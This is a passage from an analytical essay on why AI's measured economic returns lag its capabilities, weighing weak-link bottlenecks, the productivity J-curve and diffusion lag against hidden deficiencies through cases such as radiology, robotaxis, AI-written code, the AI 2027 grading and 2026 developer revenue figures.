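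Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then goes to infinity before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. This fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real trend, so it doesn't match the present economy, though the economy could still switch to that path later.

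In the slow simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3%. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence of how far automation will eventually go.

The model's critics mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Estimates of σ can't settle this, because they are based on machines that each did a limited set of tasks, whereas people would no longer be a weak link if an AI could do any task.

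In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects bottlenecks even in the subjects where AI is strongest. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he notes, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward while they delay its benefits, since breaking one link is enough to damage the chain. This supports Kokotajlo's view that an economy showing little effect from AI is poor reassurance about risk.

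### The productivity J-curve

Even where AI could raise output substantially, firms may first have to redesign their procedures, retrain staff and develop new products. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this spending creates valuable assets that national accounts record poorly. Productivity growth therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high when they collect the benefits.

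A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom normally makes one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and each worker makes 1.15 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
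| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

In years 2 and 3 a statistician sees 100 paid workers and 90 units of goods, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. In year 4 it seems to rise by 28%, although the firm produces only 15% more than it did at the start. Even 15% overstates the rise in TFP, because some of the extra output is the return on the 20 worker-years the firm invested in its new procedures. If a normal return would be 3 units a year, TFP rose by about 12%.

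Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have made US TFP 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017. The first version of the paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), also put the gap at 11.3% in 2004 and found that AI's own effect was still small but growing. The gap therefore widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017, while US labour productivity growth over much the same period was 1.5 points lower than before. The two measures aren't identical, but hidden investment leaves most of the slowdown unexplained, especially since some of that investment also went uncounted before 2004.

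There is some evidence of the curve in AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which firms that adopted industrial AI were disrupted at first, and most then improved. The paper places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the same curve. Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that the American economy as a whole had begun to benefit.

But a dip doesn't show that a recovery is coming. If the firm in the table had reorganised around a system that didn't work, its figures would have been the same until year 4.

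### Electric motors and computers

The case for patience relies heavily on historical examples, such as the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Factory owners could replace the engine with an electric motor and keep the belts, or give every machine its own motor. As Baily and colleagues explain, electric drive usually wasted less energy than belts, so owners benefited just from replacing the old equipment. It also let them rearrange the factory, because machines no longer had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Power stations were operating in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't supply half of American factories' power until around 1920, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade.

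The economic historian Paul David drew the parallel with computers in 1990, three years after Robert Solow remarked that they were missing from the productivity statistics. A few years later, in the mid-1990s, US labour productivity growth roughly doubled.

The boom lasted only about a decade, so even a technology that eventually raises productivity growth may do so only for a while. Syverson (2022) reports in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, even though computers kept improving. Baily and colleagues think weak growth despite smartphones, cloud computing and mature machine learning should temper hopes of another boom.

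A more basic weakness is that people remember electricity and computers because they succeeded, so the time those technologies took can't show how often a technology with poor early returns goes on to succeed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers among technologies that drew similar excitement and have more or less fizzled so far. If, hypothetically, 20 much-praised technologies had little to show after ten years and five of them later transformed the economy, that record would suggest a 25% chance for the next one. Nobody seems to have an agreed list from which to count the real numbers. The Segway is also a poor comparison for AI, which has hundreds of millions of users.

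History suggests that a technology that works can still take a long time to produce returns. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites David for a possible lag of 20 to 30 years, and calls delay the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns on AI are. The calculation doesn't support that claim. With a median delay of 25 years, three years without returns would lower belief in a lag, though only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

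AI may also take less time than electricity did to produce returns. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas a firm can start using a chatbot within a day. But the firm still has to change who does what, which was the slow part of adopting electric motors.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for a long delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. In Second Thoughts' summary, they describe four stages:

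- **Invention:** researchers find new methods, such as better ways to train a model.
- **Innovation:** developers turn these into products for a particular use.
- **Adoption:** people and firms choose to use the products.
- **Diffusion:** organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

Most capability tests concern the first stage, but most economic returns come from the last two. The stages also feed back into each other, because developers learn what to fix when people use the system. Second Thoughts contrasts the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years because engineers had to find many of the problems on real roads.

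The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why cautious industries adopt AI slowly, but it is also an example of a hidden deficiency. Their theory combines slow adoption with hidden deficiencies, because part of the delay is the time it takes to discover what a system can't do.

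User counts can overstate AI's economic effect. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study that reported these figures estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving a quarter of the time in those hours. As in Hulten's calculation, the total gain is small because the large saving applies to a small share of hours. Personal computers cost far more than chatbot accounts, and their owners may have used them for more hours, so generative AI's apparently faster adoption doesn't necessarily mean a larger economic effect.

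Second Thoughts offers several replies. Firms might not need to reorganise to use a sufficiently flexible AI, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that AI workers would fit into the economy quickly. New firms built around AI could also take customers from slower ones, as Uber took them from taxi companies. And some valuable skills, such as programming, may be trainable in the laboratory and might then carry over to other work.

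The recent pace of AI progress supports this last reply, at least within software. METR's time horizons have grown far too quickly for each improvement to have waited for ordinary firms to reorganise around the previous one. But METR's tasks are tidy, more like chess than driving in traffic, so progress on them is weaker evidence about work whose quality only customers can judge.

The reply about flexible AI can't explain why returns are missing now, unless today's systems fall short of that flexibility.

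### Predictions that a hidden deficiency does not share

If returns are missing because AI affects only a small share of the economy's work, it should produce solid savings wherever people do use it, with real customers and ordinary staff. The economy-wide total should rise as firms use it for more tasks, even if the model doesn't improve. If the model instead has a hidden deficiency, savings found in tests should shrink or disappear in daily work.

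Weak links should produce queues, such as finished code waiting for review, and hiring more reviewers should then raise output with the same model. Extra reviewers would also help if the model wrote bad code, but they would spend their time differently. Review is the bottleneck if reviewers approve nearly everything but can't keep up, whereas reviewers who rewrite half the code are making up for the model's mistakes.

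The J-curve predicts that the firms that reorganise most will look worst at first, then overtake the others without a better AI model. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) shows why economy-wide data are a poor place to look for this pattern. In the paper's economic model, AI pays off fully only after firms invest in reorganising. Its preliminary estimates are consistent both with too little of that investment and with weak links.

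Comparisons within a single company could better show whether returns are missing because the company hasn't reorganised or because the model isn't good enough. Suppose two offices of an insurer use the same AI system, but only one has rewritten its procedures. If that office's performance dips and then overtakes the other's, the other office needed to reorganise. If neither office improves until a better model arrives, and both then improve at the same time, the old model wasn't good enough.

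## Earlier forecasts that can now be checked

Few companies have run comparisons like that. Older forecasts can help tell the explanations apart, because once a forecast's date has passed, people can check whether the technology worked, who used it and what held it back.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though the machine learning podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years".

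Those ten years end in late 2026, and radiologists are doing well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* cites an American College of Radiology projection that the workforce will grow steadily until 2055.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on a conversion claim about hospitals, regulators and the rest of a radiologist's job. That claim had to hold over a long period, because training takes about ten years from the start of medical school. A doctor who wrote about the prediction for The New Republic in 2024 was in college when Hinton made it and was in the second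 year of residency when the article appeared.

AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton has since told the New York Times he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. He says he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Checking this narrower forecast requires evidence of how the software performs rather than data on radiologists' pay.

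Early test results seemed to support him. In 2017 Stanford researchers compared a model called CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 chest X-rays. The model scored 0.435 at detecting pneumonia and the radiologists averaged 0.387 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But the researchers used the radiologists' own labels as the correct answers, so the test measured agreement with radiologists, who often disagreed with one another, rather than whether the patients had pneumonia.

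Models also did worse in new hospitals. In 2018 a team led by John Zech trained a similar model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the model ranked them correctly about 93% of the time if they came from the same two institutions, but only about 82% of the time if they came from Indiana University. The model had learned to recognise where an image came from. This helped in the original test because about a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. It didn't help in Indiana, so the original test had hidden a deficiency in the model.

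The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Most look for a particular finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and a radiologist still examines the images and signs the report. The law encourages this, because a doctor who is liable for whatever the software misses has good reason to check the whole image again. Some malpractice insurers also exclude mistakes by AI. Hospitals often can't charge extra for using AI. In a sample of ten products, only one had an American billing code, and that code also required human work.

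Regulation doesn't always rule out autonomous AI, though. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform biopsies, talk to patients and teach. Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. If AI had taken over all of that reading, 64 radiologists could have done the work of 100, and doctors would have had to order 56% more scans to keep all 100 busy. The other tasks therefore explain why the profession would have survived, but not why demand for radiologists stayed so strong.

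Hidden deficiency best explains the missing savings in the first few years, when models lost accuracy when used at another hospital. It is harder to say why the better products since then haven't saved more. A radiologist who has to check every image saves little time whether the software is excellent or mediocre, so we can't judge the software's quality from the missing savings. Hospitals could measure it by having the software and radiologists read the same images separately, then following the patients to see which readings were right.

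### Driverless cars

Carmakers' forecasts were easier to check because the companies promised a service by a given year. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services in 2021. In 2017 General Motors told investors to expect a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

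All three forecasts failed. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, but usually with an employee at the wheel. It didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public there until October 2020. Uber sold its self-driving unit that year, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had backed together. By then the industry had spent billions of dollars and earned almost nothing from fares.

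The cars could already handle ordinary traffic. Waymo reported to California's regulator that its test drivers had taken over only about once every 11,000 miles in 2018. The difficulty was that there are many kinds of unusual situation, each very rare. If there are 1,000 kinds and a car meets each one once in a million miles, it will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but a 100-mile demonstration has a 90% chance of including none. Engineers who fix one kind would prevent only a thousandth of the failures.

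A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 showed how serious such a gap could be. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Federal investigators found that the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

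Regulation was a weaker explanation for the delay, at least in Arizona, which allowed driverless cars before most companies were ready to operate them. For years, the right explanation was a hidden deficiency in the technology, but this didn't mean driverless taxis would never work. Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025, and about 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas by early 2026.

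Fares were a poor guide to progress because the company has to pay someone to sit in the car whether it needs urgent help every 1,000 miles or every 50,000, so a fiftyfold improvement in reliability saves nothing in wages. The saving comes only when the company can remove the driver, and then almost all at once. Returns can therefore stay flat for years while engineers steadily remove a hidden deficiency.

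This reasoning applies less well to AI that drafts text or code, because users can benefit from drafts that are usually right and fix the rest. Years without any return would therefore be a worse sign for a drafting tool than for a driverless car.

Robotaxis were also not guaranteed to succeed. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Tesla did not begin a paid service until June 2025, when it started a small one in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat.

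Even Waymo's success is tiny compared with the whole economy. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides equal the work of 4,000 drivers, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues imagined self-driving vehicles replacing 2 million. Waymo's cars also cost a great deal to develop, and the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo was still losing billions of dollars in 2025. Waymo has largely overcome the hidden deficiency in the places where it operates, but it has not yet made a profit or visibly raised national productivity.

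### AI's share of the code

More recent forecasts have much shorter deadlines. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). People who repeat the prediction tend to leave out his qualification that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do those things.

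Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The most generous interpretation is Anthropic's own, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the prediction on that basis a little over seven months later. Amodei had just called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, though he added that this held on many teams, not uniformly. Redwood, an AI safety organisation that drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts also count.

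By January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70 to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. The company had still not claimed 90%, so Amodei was wrong about the date. But he was right that a very large change was about to happen, since the share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

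Redwood estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. It read his prediction as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. Its author, who had expected a miss, calculated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit is a fairly mild penalty. It is a likelihood ratio of two, which would move an observer from even odds to about two-thirds belief in the sceptic.

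The prediction was much less accurate outside Anthropic. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. It estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the functions that American contributors added to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by December 2024. Microsoft's chief executive gave a similar figure for his company in April 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of proposed code changes in open-source AI projects by mid-2026.

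The 17% covers only AI use that leaves a trace, and many programmers leave none, so it doesn't show that the share has fallen since 2024. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to identify about 850,000 changes made with Claude Code. Looking up the accounts of known bots, the method most adoption studies rely on, found only 3.3% of those changes. The true share outside Anthropic could be several times 17%, but nobody has shown that it was close to 90% by September 2025.

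The gap between Anthropic and other companies suggests diffusion lag, since those companies can buy Claude Code too. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's staff are unusually good at using AI, have strong reasons to try it, and sometimes get new models before customers do.

Amodei's figure is an even weaker measure of economic returns. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might now have AI add 900 lines of test scripts and small tools that nobody much needed. AI would then write 90% of the code, but useful output would hardly change. Redwood guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make its engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff,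 the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

Daniotti and colleagues measured a much smaller effect in the 2024 data. When a programmer went from not using AI to having it write 30% of their code, their code contributions rose by 2.4%. The researchers estimate that the US spends $400 to $600 billion a year on programming work, so a 2.4% gain would be worth $9.6 to $14.4 billion a year. They consider this conservative, and their data end before coding agents became widely used. Even so, the result shows that AI can write about a third of a programmer's code while raising output by much less than a third.

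### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

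A scenario this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent predictions and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten will is about 11%. The writers therefore graded how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. A score of 100% means the same speed, and 50% means half the speed.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives higher results, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Computing power is an input that developers buy, not a capability or an economic return.

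Progress on coding tests was slower than the scenario predicted. The writers expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Their forecast for METR's time horizons is harder to grade. Measured at an 80% success rate, the horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the writers' original model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

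The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI companies' software research, mostly because the writers now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. A slower rate of improvement mattered much less, according to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders.

OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Respondents to a broader forecasting survey similarly overestimated the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the actual figure was 81%, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

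Capabilities arrived later than forecast on some of the main tests, while developers' revenue arrived on time or early. This is the reverse of the gap most people are trying to explain. The forecasters seem to have underestimated how much customers would pay for a given level of capability. Their predictions didn't cover whether those customers made a profit from it.

In July 2026 the writers raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, but they had also changed what they counted. Dropping the mid-2025 test scores would tend to raise the average, while dropping the late-2025 predictions about computing power would tend to lower it. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. Several non-numerical predictions for mid-2026 had also failed, including one that China would combine its AI companies into a single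 national effort.

Neither grade shows whether AI will speed up its own development once it automates coding, which is the scenario's central claim. A pace of 75% suggests that coding automation will arrive a few months late if the trend continues, but the earlier years can go roughly as predicted even if the speed-up never happens.

### The economists' forecast for 2030

In a survey by Karger and colleagues with the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year despite marked progress in AI. On average, they gave moderate AI progress by 2030 a probability of 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

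Their other economic forecasts were similarly cautious. They expected TFP growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, compared with about 1% in 2025. The computing boom of the late 1990s may have added 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. They expected 61.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work at the beginning of 2030, only half a percentage point less than they expected if AI progress were slow.

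They gave diffusion lag as a reason most often, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some of these would hold back growth regardless of what AI could do.

This forecast predicts ordinary growth, so ordinary growth in 2030 wouldn't refute it. Ordinary growth would also be weak evidence about which AI scenario had come true. The economists' combined forecasts give an 80% range of 0.7 to 4.6% for average annual GDP growth in the years to 2030, or 1.2 to 6.4% if AI progress is rapid. If both ranges are treated as bell curves, growth of 2.5% would be about 0.6 times as likely under rapid progress as in the overall forecast. Observing 2.5% growth should therefore lower a 14% probability of rapid progress to about 8%. Growth of 5%, which would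 be extraordinary for the United States, should raise the same 14% to only about 30%.

Checking the forecast properly requires testing the AI systems separately from measuring growth. If the systems can do what the moderate scenario describes and growth is still 2.5%, the economists were right about both parts of the forecast. If growth is 2.5% because AI stalled in 2027, the economists were right about growth for the wrong reason, and their claim about how AI capabilities convert into growth is still untested.

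The researchers contacted several thousand experts of all kinds, but the survey's final sample included only 69 economists, two of them from the group of especially well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for the possibility that nearly all economists rely on the same few historical examples.

### What a handful of cases can establish

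People remember Hinton's prediction because it was so confident and so wrong. Driverless cars are a natural example for anyone who wants to show that AI takes longer than expected, and now also that it eventually succeeds. Neither case was chosen at random from past forecasts. Even four randomly chosen cases would reveal little about how often each explanation is right. If two of the four involved a hidden deficiency, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 7% to 93%.

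Longer lists are better but have a similar problem, because people who make striking claims in public are more likely to end up on them than people who quietly expected ordinary progress. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews many public statements and marks several bold ones as false, including a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025.

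Surveys avoid some of this by asking everyone the same questions in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 and argues that although forecasters as a whole overshot, they shouldn't change their views much as a result. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, so the actual scores can help to judge individual forecasters. But some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think test scores are a poor measure of it. Even if they predicted every score correctly, that wouldn't show whether they are right about this.

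A single case can still refute a general rule. Waymo disproves the rule that years of missing revenue mean a technology will never work, and radiology disproves the rule that AI that beats experts on a test set will replace them within a decade. Estimating how often people make either mistake would require a list of forecasts that someone compiled before knowing the outcomes, including unremarkable ones.

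## Revenue as a measure of what AI can do

A developer's revenue is the total that all its customers pay, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of examples. Customers also have good reason to judge a product carefully when they are spending their own money. Some writers therefore trust revenue more than test scores, and conclude from low revenue that AI systems still lack something important.

### If AI could do the work, firms would pay for it

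The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI systems were nearly as capable as knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), firms would spend far more on them. People often explain AI's limited use outside programming by saying that technology takes a long time to spread, which Patel calls "cope". He thinks an AI that really equalled a knowledge worker would be much easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes, and a firm that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Companies hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel would expect firms to spend trillions on AI that could match them, but they spend far less.

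He borrows part of the argument from Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, without anyone redesigning it for them first. Byrnes answers that AGI will be able to do whatever lets these people fit in so quickly. If Byrnes is right, the decades that factories took to adopt electric motors are the wrong comparison.

Byrnes argues that an AI as able as a person would spread fast. Patel concludes from AI's slow spread that it isn't as able as a person. The logic is sound, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose an AI that could do any remote job had been on sale for a year, and the median firm took six months to start using it, which is slower than firms usually are to put a new employee to work. About three-quarters of remote work would have moved to AI by now. Remote workers earn roughly $20 trillion a year, so even at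 a tenth of the wages it replaced, AI would bring in $1.5 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion in late 2026.

Skilled immigrants don't always fit in quickly. A foreign surgeon may spend years requalifying before a hospital lets her operate, however skilled she is. Similar rules could keep a fully capable AI out of medicine, but they wouldn't apply to marketing or bookkeeping. This exception is therefore too small to support the idea that human-level AI is already on sale and firms are just slow to notice.

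But hardly anyone believes it is on sale. People disagree about why systems that can do some of the work haven't earned more, and the comparison with immigrants is much less helpful for that question. Unlike a new colleague, an AI that does a third of an accountant's tasks requires someone to split up the job, check the results and find something else for the accountant to do. This kind of reorganisation slowed the adoption of electric motors. A partly capable system could therefore spread slowly even if it worked as well as its test scores suggested.

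We also can't tell from low revenue which ability AI lacks. Patel thinks it is mainly learning on the job, but he bases this on other evidence. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, and that people are valuable because they can learn such things without one.

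Patel also points out that AI developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that most of this spending would be wasted if models were about to learn from experience as people do. One could object that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

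This is reasonable evidence of a hidden deficiency, but it would be about as persuasive if revenue were ten times higher. Revenue would also be just as low if models learned well on the job but made too many expensive mistakes.

Patel's other explanation for low revenue is that the best office workers produce a disproportionate share of the value. If one consultant in a firm of ten produces 55 units of value and the other nine produce 5 each, an AI that matched the median consultant could replace 90% of the staff, who produce only 45% of the value. Comparing AI with a typical worker would therefore make it look more valuable than it is, and its revenue could jump once it matched the best workers.

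### What all remote work is worth

Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue to estimate when AI would automate all remote work. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out that no benchmark measures this ability, and preferred to extrapolate a quantity with an obvious finishing line. He put the line at the total wages of people whose jobs can be done from home, which he estimated in four steps:

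1. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. Together these figures give 27.6% of GDP (0.60 × 0.46), or about $7.4 trillion a year.
3. The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output. If other countries had the same proportion of remote work, the world total would be four times as large, or about $30 trillion.
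4. Most countries have a smaller proportion, so Erdil reduced the total to $20 trillion.

The last step is a judgement, but it hardly affects the forecast. If revenue doubles every year, raising the threshold from $20 trillion to $30 trillion delays the date when revenue reaches it by only seven months.

Patel also exaggerated the gap. He wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low, meaning it would have to grow ten-thousandfold. OpenAI's run rate was then about $20 billion and Anthropic's about $9 billion. Ten thousand times their total is $290 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. The $20 trillion wage bill was about 700 times their revenue, or slightly under three orders of magnitude. By late 2026, the wage bill was about 150 times their revenue, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

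Patel's conclusion still holds after the correction, since a factor of 150 is enormous. But the correction matters a lot for extrapolation, because revenue has to double about thirteen times to grow ten-thousandfold and just over seven times to grow 150-fold.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026

These comparisons rely on run rates, which can be misleading. There is no standard method for calculating one, and a company can base it on a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). For a company growing this fast, the run rate is also much higher than the revenue it has booked. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), but a leaked prospectus put its revenue for the whole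 year at $4.6 billion.

OpenAI's revenue figures caused confusion in autumn 2026. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had taken an August figure of $40 billion, calculated by the methods Anthropic uses, and added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to them. By OpenAI's own method, revenue was about $50 billion after that growth, so the starting point must have been nearer $29 billion.

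The two companies treat sales through partners differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, the developer records $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting. Futurum Group says Anthropic's use of gross accounting makes its headline figures look larger than those of companies that report net revenue.

The table lists the main run rates and where each comes from.

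| End of | Company | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI | about $20 billion | AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | $9 billion | Futurum Group |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion | Futurum Group |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $71 billion | Company filings |
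| October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Company filings |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The Anthropic filings are the most reliable of these, because the company published them before it went public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives the October run rate and the $10 billion increase over the month. The filings also contain booked revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports as $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI is still private, and the figure of $10 billion for its third-quarter revenue comes from one anonymous source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

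OpenAI's growth then apparently stopped. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that the company's run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The report's sources mostly blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2.

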